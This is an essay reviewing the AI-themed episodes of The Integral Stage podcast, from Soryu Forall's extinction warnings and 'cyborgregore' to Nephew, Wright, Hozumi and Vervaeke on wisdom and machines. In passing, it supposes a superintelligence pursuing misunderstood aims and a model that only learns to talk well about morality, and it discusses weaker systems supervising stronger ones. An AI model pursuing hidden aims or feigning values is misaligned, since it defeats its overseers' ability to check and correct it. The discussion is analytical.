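# AI risk conversations on Layman Pascal's podcast The Integral Stage

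## The podcast, its host and its first questions about AI, 2021 to spring 2023

The Integral Stage is a podcast and YouTube channel by Bruce Alderman and Layman Pascal, who use it for long conversations about philosophy, spirituality and social change. In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they began a numbered series about artificial intelligence called The Soul of AI. Its guests have included a Zen monk, a shaman, software engineers and a cognitive scientist. Some feared that AI could destroy civilization, and at least one thought it was an empty trick.

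Podstatus' *The Integral Stage* (2025) lists Alderman as the show's creator, producer and occasional host, and Pascal as "Interviewer, Co-Conspirator, and Digital Shaman". The shaman title is only partly a joke. San Diego Integral's *Integral Shamanism vs. the Metacrisis with Layman Pascal* announces a talk on what shamanic practice, including its dealings with "nonhuman intelligences", might offer a world in crisis. According to the announcement, Pascal grew up on the islands of the Pacific Northwest, attended the University of Victoria and taught meditation and yoga in Japan, Norway, Canada and the Caribbean. His own biographical note, which the podcaster Michael Garfield reprinted in *Fostering "Prodigies of Uncertainty" with Layman Pascal*, describes him as a former meditation teacher and philosopher who is "feeling much better now". He has written about the spiritual teacher G. I. Gurdjieff,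 the occult and nihilism. No known essay by him on AI predates 2023, so he seems to have entered the series without a published position on the subject.

Alderman came to the show from universities and internet forums. He earned a master's degree in integral psychology in 2005 and taught in Asia for several years, according to Dharma College's faculty profile, *Bruce Alderman*. He moderated online discussion groups for years before turning to video, according to Integral Life's *Bruce Alderman*. He later wrote a white paper on how algorithms sort people into closed political worlds, and he advises a start-up that uses AI to assess leaders' psychological maturity, according to Integral European Conference's *ALDERMAN, Bruce*. He therefore has a professional interest in AI proving useful and a scholarly interest in the harm it does.

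The show's stated purpose is partly to "reflect the larger integrative meta-community back to itself". This community is the cluster of thinkers, podcasts and retreat centres that the writer Joe Lightfoot named the "liminal web" in 2021. *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis*, a 2025 white paper by insiders Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin, describes a set of partly overlapping groups on the edge of academic life that often know little of one another's projects. Pascal acts as a go-between for these groups.

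### The ideas behind the show

The podcast takes its name from integral theory, the work of the American writer Ken Wilber, who set out to fit science, psychology, culture and spirituality onto one developmental map. The map has four quadrants: a person's inner life, the culture a group shares, the individual body and its behaviour, and the social and ecological systems around it. It also has levels, since Wilber holds that people and cultures can grow through stages of increasing complexity. Someone who applied the map to a chatbot would give equal attention to its effect on a user's state of mind, what people come to believe about it, what users do with it and the companies that sell it.

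Pascal accepts the theory with conditions, as an earlier debate shows. In *Discussing one of the Most Un-debated Topics in the Integral World*, he and Frank Visser, a longtime critic of Wilber, argued about Eros, Wilber's name for a drive in the cosmos toward greater complexity and consciousness. Visser called the idea a theology posing as a theory of evolution. Pascal liked it as a poetic metaphor and thought two stronger readings might become testable: that organisms exploit some energy science has not recognised, or that the basic conditions of reality make certain evolutionary paths likelier than others. He disliked the idea of a force that arrives from outside nature to fill the gaps in an explanation. He said supporters of Eros would first have to phrase it as a hypothesis, and that many of them did not want to do that work. The debate was not about AI, but it is a useful example of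 how Pascal treats a spiritual claim on scientific ground, by looking for a version he can keep and then asking how it could be tested.

Metamodernism is a loose movement that seeks a culture beyond postmodern irony and doubt while keeping their lessons. A typical example would be a film that mocks its own sentimentality and still means it. People disagree about the word. The cultural theorists Vermeulen and van den Akker applied it in 2010 to a new sensibility in art and media. The writers behind the pen name Hanzi Freinacht later used it for a political programme, and others attached it to spiritual practice. *Metamodernism and the Perception of Context* (Rowson, 2021), adapted from Rowson's preface to an anthology that Pascal helped to edit, begins by calling metamodernism "a feeling". Nørgaard and colleagues prefer "integrative" because, in their view, "metamodern" has become synonymous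 with one school, much as a brand of tissues came to stand for all tissues.

Sensemaking means working out, alone or together, what is happening and what matters in a confusing situation. A family does it when comparing news reports to decide whether to flee a wildfire, and voters do it before an election. People in the liminal web usually distinguish it from meaning-making, the search for a purpose in life.

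A society that has lost the ability to make sense of its problems will struggle to solve them. This concern leads to the idea of the metacrisis, which holds that ecological, political, technological and spiritual crises share underlying causes. According to *Metacrisis*, an online overview of the idea's history, the word took on this sense in the integral scene around 2015, in a book that combined Wilber's theory with the critical realism of the philosopher Roy Bhaskar. The book's editors wanted a term that covered both the inner side of the world's troubles, such as worldviews and religious life, and the outer side. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the best-known speaker on the subject, later shifted the emphasis to the outer side. He looks for "generator functions", structural causes that keep producing new dangers. One of them is the multipolar trap, in which each party acts sensibly for itself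 but together they produce a result nobody wanted.

Schmachtenberger's account of AI risk begins with competition between companies. Suppose that one company adopts a culture of wisdom and careful safety work. A rival that cares only for speed releases its product first and takes the customers, and the careful company shrinks or gives up its care. On this view, reckless AI is one symptom of a wider disorder that also wrecks fisheries and feeds arms races. The more familiar account begins with the alignment problem, the technical challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend or what is good. If engineers fail to do this with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, the result could be human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, which writers in the field call an existential risk.

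*Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, goes further and argues that if civilization as a whole is out of line with human values, aligning AI has to include aligning the economic and political institutions that build it. Schmachtenberger thinks the present system may settle into either a chain of catastrophes that nobody coordinates to stop or an authoritarian order that stops them through surveillance and control. He hopes for a "third attractor" that solves the coordination problem without tyranny, perhaps using digital tools for public deliberation like those Taiwan has tried.

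The argument about competition is sound, and researchers in AI governance make it too. But a cautious laboratory with no rivals would still face the technical problem, because it could train a system whose goals it had misunderstood. The broader claim, that civilization has been misaligned since farming began, is open to more doubt, because textbooks on AI governance tend to hold that industrial society has on balance made life better.

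Within the metacrisis camp, Schmachtenberger and Rowson disagree about how much better culture or education can achieve, which matters a good deal for a podcast with many monks and coaches as guests. Schmachtenberger holds that they may achieve nothing while the incentives stay as they are, because wise people will lose to their competitors. Rowson has answered that collective action problems themselves have emotional, educational and spiritual roots, and he points to the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that solved them. If Schmachtenberger is right, a guest who offers meditation as a response to AI should explain to Pascal how the meditators would survive the competition.

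### Attention and votes: the episodes of 2021 and 2022

The AI conversations are recordings with short written descriptions, and no transcripts have been found. The descriptions are good evidence of who the guests were, what they discussed and sometimes a guest's main claim, but they don't show how guests argued for their claims or how hard Pascal questioned them. The episode dates come from the audio feed, which sometimes received several episodes on one day, so a conversation may be older than its date.

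Before 2023 the subject came up in Love the System, a series about how societies organise themselves, with episodes on monetary theory, Freemasonry and preparing for disasters. The episodes are described in My Podcast Data's directory of the show, *The Integral Stage Expanded Universe (ISEU)*. The guest on 27 August 2021 was Avi Tuschman, an evolutionary anthropologist and former speechwriter for a president of Peru who had become an entrepreneur in psychometric AI, the use of AI in psychological measurement. He worked in AI, but the conversation was about people spreading and believing misinformation on social media. Tuschman suggested learning from Wikipedia, where volunteers write and check articles under common rules.

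A month later, Pascal discussed the political side of this worry with Marc Gafni, a spiritual teacher and co-founder of the Center for Integral Wisdom. They talked about AI and how manipulative algorithms make informed voting, and sensemaking in general, more difficult. Software that chooses what people read can shape their opinions long before they vote, and even an accurate count will then record the manipulated opinions. They also discussed techno-feudalism, the idea that the owners of digital platforms hold power over users much as lords once did over tenants. One possible remedy was liquid democracy, in which citizens can either vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust more. Gafni also wanted a cultural remedy, based on shared first principles and a shared story, although the problem is at least half commercial.

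Welf von Hören, whose episode appeared on 14 January 2022, was more hopeful. He had co-founded a company whose app, Potential, is meant to make phones help their owners follow their own plans rather than distract them. Most free online services earn more the longer people look at them, a model known as the attention economy. Von Hören and Pascal considered replacing it with an "intention economy", in which technology would help people set goals and keep to them, and AI might help them find decisions that are good for everyone involved. They also asked whether the profiling that companies already do could benefit the people profiled. This is the difficult part of the scheme, because an app that has enough information about someone to keep her to her resolutions could also steer her elsewhere. Much therefore depends on who owns the app and how it makes money.

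Two more episodes of the series fit the same pattern. In September 2021 the philosopher Forrest Landry's conversation focused on how human groups work together, although his research interest in the interface between the organic and the inorganic was an obvious opening to discuss machines. In May 2022 Jim Rutt, a former technology executive, discussed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and distinguished moderating people's manners from moderating their opinions. Rutt is a leading figure in Game B, a movement that looks for a social order not driven by destructive competition.

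When these descriptions mention AI, they present it as a tool people use. A platform may use it to capture attention or sway a vote, or a better company may use it to do some good. The worry in 2021 and 2022 was that people would use such software to manipulate others. The descriptions don't mention the possibility that a machine could have its own aims or be conscious. These questions may still have come up in passing during hours of talk, and a series about social systems would naturally lean toward voting and media.

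### Why AI got its own series

By spring 2023 Pascal and Alderman had decided that AI no longer fitted inside Love the System. They explained why in the new series' opening statement, which appears in the description of The Integral Stage's *THE SOUL OF A.I. #2*. They wrote that AI suited the older series but deserved its own because large language models had developed and spread so fast over the previous six months. A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. Pascal and Alderman cited the public's quick adoption of the technology and its potential to take over many tasks once thought exclusively human. They said it might be too early to tell, but it felt like the edge of "an epochal change".

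The older series continued alongside the AI conversations. Podm8, another podcast directory, lists a Love the System episode on indigenous data sovereignty in June 2023 and one on "post-libertarianism" that October. The statement appeared again, still with the words "the past six months", with the tenth AI episode, which reached the feed in December 2023.

It includes three questions for the guests. The first is how to secure people's psychological and spiritual health "in the face of such developments". This is a wider concern than manipulation, because a person could suffer from AI that deceives nobody, for instance by losing the work that gave their life purpose. But the question is worded as if people can only try to stay healthy while AI advances, and it doesn't mention the possibility of slowing AI down.

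The second question, "How do we ethically and wisely merge living and non-living intelligences?", assumes the most. It presupposes that some merging will happen and leaves open only how to do it, so a reader who would prefer to keep machines at a distance, or to stop building certain kinds of them, has no obvious way to answer. It also assumes that the machines are intelligences, which was openly disputed in 2023, and that they are not alive, which an animist might well contest. "Merge" could mean anything from using a chatbot at work to joining brains with computers, and those two cases raise largely different ethical issues.

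The last question is what wisdom the integral, metamodern and spiritual communities can bring to the challenges ahead. The premise that they have some is fair for a show made by and for those communities, but it gives guests little reason to say that contemplative practice is of no use to an AI laboratory. None of the three questions mentions the alignment problem or includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The statement mentions AI's "peril" but leaves it to the guests to say what that is.

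The first two guests gave different answers. Soryu Forall, a Zen monk, warned that the non-living intelligence might destroy civilization, while Jill Nephew, a software engineer, denied that there was any intelligence to merge with.

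## Spring 2023: Soryu Forall on superintelligence and Jill Nephew on illusion

Soryu Forall's episode reached The Integral Stage's audio feed on 25 April 2023, and Jill Nephew's followed on 14 May. Both guests thought of AI developers as magicians. Forall called them "crazy suicide wizards" in a talk at his monastery, according to Annie Lowrey's 2023 Atlantic profile, *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending*. Nephew told Pascal that they were illusionists working for profit. Unlike a wizard, an illusionist can only make an audience believe that something has been summoned.

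### Forall's argument

Forall has a degree in economics and trained in monasteries in Japan, China and India before founding the Monastic Academy (MAPLE) in Vermont. According to The Integral Stage's *THE SOUL OF A.I. #1 "Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom" w/ Soryu Forall*, he spoke of a fanatical new religion of "data-ism" and a compulsion to summon a digital superintelligence, or deity, at all costs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the word "data-ism" in *Homo Deus* (2016) for the belief that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's worth depends on how much it contributes to processing them. To someone who believed this, a machine that processed data better than any human would be worth more than any human, and building it could seem a duty even if it endangered people.

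In the talk that Lowrey heard, Forall explained how this could end in extinction. His account began seventy thousand years ago, when humans learned to communicate in stories. In the Buddha's time, he said, a few people began to get free of stories and of ignorance. The scientific and industrial revolutions then started the "utter decimation of life on this planet", and humanity destroyed life "on the same curve" as it increased its intelligence. Forall said AI was now making human intelligence obsolete, and he saw "no reason" to think it would preserve humanity, "as if we're really special".

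The history is the weakest part of Forall's argument. Intelligence and destruction have risen together, but so have population and energy use, and human intelligence also produced vaccines and nature reserves. People cleared forests because they wanted farmland and had the power to take it. Seen this way, Forall's argument is stronger, because it no longer depends on intelligence being destructive in itself. People wiped out many species without hating them, and a superintelligence with its own aims could do the same to people.

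But much then depends on what those aims are. Having no reason to expect safety is a good argument for caution. To show that extinction is likely, Forall would also have to show that developers will probably give the machine the wrong aims, or that they won't be able to tell which aims they have given it. This is the alignment problem, which many others have written about in more detail. Forall adds an explanation of why people who know about the problem keep building.

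### Compulsion and the calls to slow down

By 2026 some of the people he had in mind were asking for limits on their own work. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic delayed the general release of its model Mythos in April because of its hacking abilities, and in June proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown. The essay dismisses the proposal as a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse.

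Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for laws that would let the government block risky training and would make a laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

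Someone who wanted the deity at all costs would be unlikely to ask for this. The calls fit the multipolar trap better, since a company that fears its rivals may welcome a limit that binds every company but still refuse to stop alone. *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, a sympathetic essay about the monastery, takes a similar view. It says that the AI race will most likely end the human species, and that no one wants this but no one seems able to choose otherwise.

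Forall could reply that the leaders kept building while they asked, and that people with a compulsion sometimes ask for help. A binding limit would be a fairly good test. Companies caught in a race would probably mostly comply if they trusted their rivals to, while believers would probably look for ways around it.

### The cyborgregore

The odd word in the episode's title joins "cyborg", a mixture of organism and machine, to "egregore", which comes through French from a Greek word for "wakeful". In Western occultism, an egregore is a non-physical being that arises from a group's shared thoughts and emotions, according to *Egregores*, a wiki entry from the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning and AI risk. The Intrinsic Perspective's *The planetary egregore passes you* explains that occultists traditionally tried to summon one through joint ritual and concentration.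 Rationalists use the word, without the belief in spirits, for any group that seems to act like a being in its own right, such as America or Microsoft. For example, a company may do something that all its employees dislike.

A cyborgregore adds machines to the group. *Ontology for AI cults and cyborg egregores*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, defines the closely related "cyborg egregore" as an egregore that runs on a mixture of human and AI cognition. For example, thousands of people might discuss a doctrine with chatbots and post the conversations, and other users might copy the prompts and get the same chatbot personality preaching the same doctrine. No single person or program would be in charge, but the whole may behave as though it had goals. According to the post, a cyborg egregore can help its hosts or exploit them, and it can benefit the AI part while harming the human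 part.

Nobody seems to have recorded who coined "cyborgregore". The word was in use by April 2023, and residents of the monastery used it too, so Forall or someone near him is a likely source. Pascal explored the idea with Forall and could also have supplied the name. The *Ontology* post described the phenomenon as having no established name.

At the monastery the word later took on a stronger meaning, the collective mind of all AI systems, according to *The high control dynamics at MAPLE*, a critical letter by a former resident who left in September 2023. According to the letter, Forall said he had made contact with this mind in deep meditation. The former resident learned of some of this only after leaving. The weaker idea, of a pattern that spreads through people and software, can be tested. Researchers could shut down one chatbot personality and see whether the same doctrine reappears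 around another. But only Forall can check what he met in meditation. When Pascal debated Eros with Frank Visser, he asked supporters of the idea for a testable hypothesis, and he could fairly have asked for one here.

### Artificial Wisdom and who would align it

Forall's remedy, a system called Artificial Wisdom, starts from the common idea that power has outrun wisdom. Amodei has written about this idea too, and Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, a talk on one of Amodei's essays, traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described a "technological adolescence" in which a species can destroy its world but can't yet reliably restrain itself. Forall and Pascal thought Artificial Wisdom might "temper, balance, and constructively direct AI", but neither is known to have published a design. If a laboratory were about to put its strongest model in charge of a power grid, for example,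 such a system might advise the engineers to wait, or review the model's commands and block the dangerous ones.

Someone would also have to build the second system and know that it was wise, so the alignment problem would apply to it too. A company in a hurry could ignore the system if it only gave advice. A system that could overrule a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as one if its makers had misunderstood its aims.

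This doesn't rule out the idea. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a weaker system that people understand well might supervise a stronger one, and alignment researchers study such arrangements. The supervisor has to be reliable and hard to fool, which is a much more modest requirement than wisdom. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose an approach that needs no second system. They would build principles from contemplative traditions into an AI's own design and its model of the world, because they expect outside constraints to fail as systems improve themselves. Engineers would still need to find out whether a model had become moral or had only learned to talk well about morality.

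The monastery's answer is to work first on the people who make AI. Its community is trying to develop the "wisdom, compassion, and power" to create AI that cares for all life, according to Simonsen's *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, notes to another podcast interview. The aim dates back to at least the summer of 2023, when the summary of *Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"*, a French reprint of Lowrey's profile, described Forall as hoping to create an "enlightened AI". In *EA Buddhism Monastic Academy*, a grateful post from about 2026, one of his students passes on a teaching that the whole AI problem is religious and that the community is making a new religion to guide AI. Forall must therefore object to data-ism because he thinks it is a false or deadly religion, not simply because it is a religion, and he needs some way to show that his own is better.

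It also matters a great deal who decides what counts as wise. The former resident, who now regards the monastery as a high-control group, or cult, alleges that Forall made every significant decision and told residents, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." In the letter, the former resident describes a plan for a "cyborg guru" that would guide other AI minds, and reports residents remarking that this would in practice turn Forall's mind into a kind of AI god. This is one critic's account, and the same critic credits the training with a great deal of good. Forall's student says Forall's teaching made the student kinder and more capable. But even a gentle and modest teacher can be wrong about wisdom, and an AI built on one person's understanding of wisdom would repeat that person's mistakes wherever people used the AI.

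It is unclear whether Pascal raised any of this. The episode's description attributes the warnings about data-ism to Forall and the thinking about Artificial Wisdom to both men, so Pascal probably worked with Forall on the remedy more than he argued against it.

### Nephew's case against language models

If Nephew was right, the project would be pointless. She argued that large language models gave "no basis for an emergent wisdom culture", so nobody could make Artificial Wisdom out of them. Nobody would need it either, because no superintelligence would be coming for it to restrain.

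Jill Nephew, an engineer, had written algorithms and models for problems such as drug binding, protein folding and air pollution before founding Inqwire, a company whose software is meant to improve people's own sensemaking. She had relevant experience, but also a product to offer as an alternative to the language models she criticized. According to The Integral Stage, she said that these models had no emergent properties, no latent intelligence and no spark of consciousness, that their developers were profit-motivated illusionists, and that people should answer with a hard "no". A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others, since a machine could be intelligent without being conscious, and a company driven by profit could still sell a product that works.

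An emergent property in this debate usually means an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Nephew had some support from researchers here. That same spring, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps came from the way researchers scored the tests. When the scoring gave partial credit, sudden jumps often became steady improvement. The models still improved, though, and the paper doesn't support the claim that they have no intelligence at all.

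A 2026 result in mathematics refutes that claim. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can make five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month. So for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

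By July, work with the AI model Fable had also produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, an old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI's abilities are an illusion, because anyone with the training can check the result without trusting the company or being swayed by the model's prose.

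Nephew was speaking in 2023, about much weaker models, and can't fairly be blamed for not foreseeing particular theorems. But she had said there was no intelligence at all in the technology from which the later systems were developed. Nobody had written a disproof of Erdős's conjecture in eighty years, and mathematicians also work by recombining known methods. Both facts count against the defense that the models only recombine what people have written.

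None of this affects Nephew's claim about consciousness. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author felt, and mathematicians can check every line without learning whether the author felt anything. Some philosophers think that the right organisation of information processing is enough for consciousness, and they might take advanced reasoning as weak evidence of it. Others think consciousness needs a living body, so they wouldn't accept any theorem as evidence. Nephew's confident "no" is therefore as unproven as the opposite view, which Forall seems to have adopted later. According to the former resident's letter, Forall told his community that AI systems were "definitely suffering".

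The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since made a similar charge about motives. Their book *The AI Con* (2025), quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR* (2026), calls AI "a marketing term" that people use when they stand to profit from making a technology seem human. Developers do profit from that impression, but this doesn't show that the technology is an illusion, since drug companies also profit from drugs that work. An illusionist also knows how the trick is done, whereas the executives who asked for a slowdown in 2026 appeared to believe in the power of their own models. A less flattering explanation for their request is "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to protect itself, which is what David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan.

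Nephew's worry about human sensemaking holds up best, and it doesn't depend on the models being stupid. She found nothing "nutritious" in them for the human spirit or for society. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may get a fluent answer and stop thinking before they have worked out what they want. A better model might make this worse, because people have more reason to defer to a system that is usually right. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens and to whom, and the answer probably varies with how people use the software.

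A hard "no" is a clear policy for one person, but in a society, those who refuse AI may lose ground to those who use it, which is the problem Schmachtenberger raised about careful companies. If AI were an empty trick, the refusers would lose nothing and could wait for everyone else to notice. Since it can do valuable work, they would need laws or agreements that also bind the people who want to use it. In *THE SOUL OF A.I. #7.5*, Pascal later had Nephew back to answer other guests and talk about the problems with scaling.

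## Summer 2023: Fionn Wright, Tada Hozumi and John Vervaeke on wisdom and machines

Nephew had given language models a hard "no", but the next three guests wanted some kind of working relationship with them. Fionn Wright hoped AI would help people mature, and Tada Hozumi thought people might need better manners toward it. John Vervaeke asked whether the machines themselves could become wise.

### Wright's developmental ecosystem

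Wright grew up in a family business in Europe and Africa, learned fluent Chinese and ran three coaching companies in Shanghai, according to The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #3*. His theory, Universifying, draws on Chinese and Western integral models. He and Pascal discussed how AI might help develop "ecosystems of tools and practices" that would create a metamodern culture during the present crises. Integral European Conference's *WRIGHT, Fionn* describes the idea as a "technologically-supported full-spectrum meta-ecosystem".

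Wright's training suggests what such an ecosystem might contain. He teaches more than forty types of meditation, and he studied body-based therapy, leadership assessment and STAGES, a kind of coaching based on a model of how adults mature. AI could connect these methods. For example, a manager who keeps losing her temper might fill in a questionnaire, receive a suggested meditation, practise it for a month and then take her notes to a human coach. The software would do the matching and reminding that make coaching expensive when people do them.

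Pascal and Wright talked about tuning "these tools, or at least the use of the tools" toward wisdom. Coaches can already tune the use by telling clients to write down their own answers before opening a chatbot, which would ease Nephew's worry about people who stop thinking once they have a fluent reply. Tuning the tool depends on the companies, which could train a chatbot to ask a question before giving advice. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as maturity. If the software rewards high scores on a developmental test, users may just learn to write answers that sound mature.

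The episode's title also mentions a "Geopolitical Context", but the description doesn't include Wright's views on it. The only clue, a weak one, is me.sh's online profile *Fionn 仁飞扬*, which lists him as an advocate of "Unity in Diversity" and of the "ChinaDream", apparently the Chinese Dream, Xi Jinping's slogan for national renewal. He may therefore prefer cooperation between China and the West to a race. A shared ecosystem would face a practical obstacle, because in summer 2023 China's government issued rules that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A digital coach in Shanghai might have to give different advice from one in Vancouver, where Wright later settled.

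Wright granted that AI's existential and social risks are real but argued for concentrating on its benefits. This makes sense for someone who thinks immature leaders and cultures cause the crises, because a tool that helps people mature would also make AI safer. But adults take years to mature, if they do at all, while laboratories release new models every few months. The people who decide how to train the strongest models may never use the coaching app. Wright's plan would reduce the risk of extinction mainly if it reached them, or enough voters to change what governments do. Even then, wiser executives would face the competition that worries Schmachtenberger.

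Others in related circles have continued to pursue the idea. *CHI-enabled Deliberately Developmental Society*, the abstract of a paper for a Budapest conference in October 2026, proposes as a hypothesis that people and "wisdom-fostering AI agents" could together create a society organised around its members' growth.

### Hozumi's techno-animism

Hozumi began coaching in 2017, using work with the body to undo racism, and came to think of cultures as "bodies made of bodies", according to The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #4*. In this framework, ancestors and other unseen presences live in a culture's shared "nervous system". Hozumi and Pascal explored how a Shinto, animist approach to living intelligences might also help people deal wisely with AI and notice possibilities in it that a materialist would miss. They then discussed tantra and Kabbalah, esoteric traditions from India and Judaism,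 and a "techno-shamanist ethics and etiquette" for technology and social media.

Some of Hozumi's ideas are far from the mainstream. Michael Garfield also recorded a conversation with Hozumi about lost civilizations, magic and the Singularity, a predicted point at which technological change outruns human understanding. In Future Fossils' *Tadaaki Hozumi on Japanese Esotericism, Lost Civilizations, and The Singularity*, Garfield wrote that in twenty years he would consider the conversation either "totally insane" or prophetic.

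Animism is the view that animals, places and things can have spirits or be persons, and that people owe them something. In Shinto, spirits called *kami* can inhabit waterfalls, trees and things people make. Some Japanese people name their tools and take broken ones to a temple. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes a memorial service that a Buddhist priest held in 2018 for 109 robot dogs. The robots lay side by side on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, and about fifty people came to watch.

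An engineer who thinks only about control will ask whether a system does what it is told, while an animist would also ask how it affects the household, what it takes from people in return and when to leave it alone. Etiquette for dealing with chatbots might include keeping them away from the dinner table and not insulting them. The Shinto priest Taishi Kato takes a similar approach in *shinto intelligence*, treating AI as a mirror rather than a threat or a tool and drawing on *musubi*, the generative force of relationship.

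Animists can be courteous to a spirit that isn't friendly. People may make offerings to a dangerous river, but it is sensible to build a levee too. Similarly, courtesy toward an AI system may make people pay closer attention to it, but being courteous doesn't let them predict what it will do next, so engineers would still need tests and an off switch.

None of this requires believing that machines are conscious. *From Interiority to Interaction*, an article about Japanese cases, argues that the social effects of robots and language models depend less on any inner life than on how people and machines interact. Someone can mourn a robot dog without believing that it felt anything. Hozumi's framework is similar, because the unseen presences it describes live in a culture rather than in an object's circuits. Some animists do believe that somebody is inside the machine, and Hozumi may be one of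 them. But a spirit that inhabits a machine differs from a program that has experiences, which is what Forall seems to have meant when he told his community that AI systems were suffering.

In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying it was highly uncertain about the models' moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued in an essay that month that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous, and the two sides still disagreed in 2026. An animist could support Anthropic's measure without deciding whether the models are conscious, because cruelty also affects the person who practises it.

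### What Vervaeke thinks language models lack

Vervaeke is a psychology professor at the University of Toronto, known for the YouTube series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. The first announcements of breakthroughs in language models left him "concerned and dismayed", according to The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #5*. He proposed that he and Pascal look at AI from scientific, philosophical and spiritual angles, as he had in his long lecture *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023). In early 2024 he summarised the lecture for the philosopher D. C. Schindler and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau, in a discussion that Pageau (2024) posted as *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*.

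According to the summary, Vervaeke was dismayed because he had hoped cognitive scientists would understand intelligence before anyone built it. Instead, engineers built a powerful machine by tinkering, and scientists learned almost nothing from it about how intelligence works. He compared this to the atomic bomb, which people stood and watched explode because they didn't understand the radiation.

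The missing science, in Vervaeke's view, concerns relevance realization, the ability to pick out the information that matters and ignore nearly all the rest without checking it first. *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing* gives the example of the sentence "Today will be windy". It has the same logical implications for a sailor, a child with a kite and someone who plans to stay in and watch films, but each of them will draw different conclusions from it. Rules alone can't determine what is relevant. Someone who follows the rule "be kind" has to know what kindness means toward a child, a friend or a stranger, and any rules for those cases would need further rules for applying them, so the person eventually has to use judgment.

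GPT-4 often seemed to have such judgment, but Vervaeke (2023) said in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 04 16* that to a significant degree it was imitating people's. He added that information is relevant only to a being with real needs. Living things are "autopoietic", or self-making. They have to keep themselves going, so they care about some information more than other information. GPT-4 had no such need and therefore didn't care.

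A viewer of the lecture complained in *an interesting video about implications* (2023) that words such as "autopoiesis" and "emergence" tend to stand in for things we don't understand. A more specific problem is that Vervaeke's argument explains why information matters *to* an organism, but doesn't show that a machine without needs will be bad at finding what matters to someone else. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture has no metabolism and may not have cared about the answer, but it passed over an enormous number of useless approaches and found the relevant steps.

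Vervaeke also said that the models lacked general intelligence in a measurable sense. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Vervaeke said a language model could score in the top tenth on a law exam and still fail to write a good eleventh-grade philosophy essay. But Spearman's finding is about how scores vary across many people. One model with uneven abilities doesn't contradict it, just as one mathematician who can't spell doesn't. A fair test would compare the scores of many models across different tests. A 2026 model could also write the essay easily.

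### Rationality, wisdom and thresholds

Vervaeke's distinction between intelligence and rationality holds up better. Intelligence depends on ignoring things, so intelligent people will sometimes ignore the wrong ones. An investor who has done well from one company may notice all the good news about it and skip the accounts, and being more intelligent may only help them find better excuses. Rationality is the ability to catch and correct this self-deception, and Vervaeke thinks it requires caring about the truth. He estimated that intelligence accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the variation in people's rationality, and even less of the variation in wisdom.

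Wisdom, as he describes it, goes further, letting people see through illusion and find what matters in messy, unfamiliar situations. Cultures have cultivated it through what he calls ecologies of practices, sets of habits that correct one another. For example, meditation might loosen a fixed idea, and an argument with friends might stop a foolish new one from replacing it. He said that by these standards, developers were making highly intelligent and highly irrational machines that made things up and didn't care that they did.

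Vervaeke distrusted both the apocalyptic and the utopian forecasts because they extrapolated from a single trend, although many things affect how AI develops. In *Mentoring the Machines*, an Into the Impossible interview about the book he wrote with the editor Sean Coyne, he preferred to talk about thresholds, points at which people have to choose. These choices include whether to give machines bodies and whether to pay for machines that can truly correct themselves. He thought that if people decline, they will live with a powerful "pantomime" of intelligence, while accepting may give them real agents. He also thought robotic bodies would make the alignment problem harder by orders of magnitude.

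In early 2024, Vervaeke concluded from the ten months since his lecture that many predictions had been premature. That conclusion was also premature, given what models could do in mathematics by 2026. But his idea of thresholds still holds, because test scores can't show whether a company will decide to build robots.

### Silicon sages and the alignment problem

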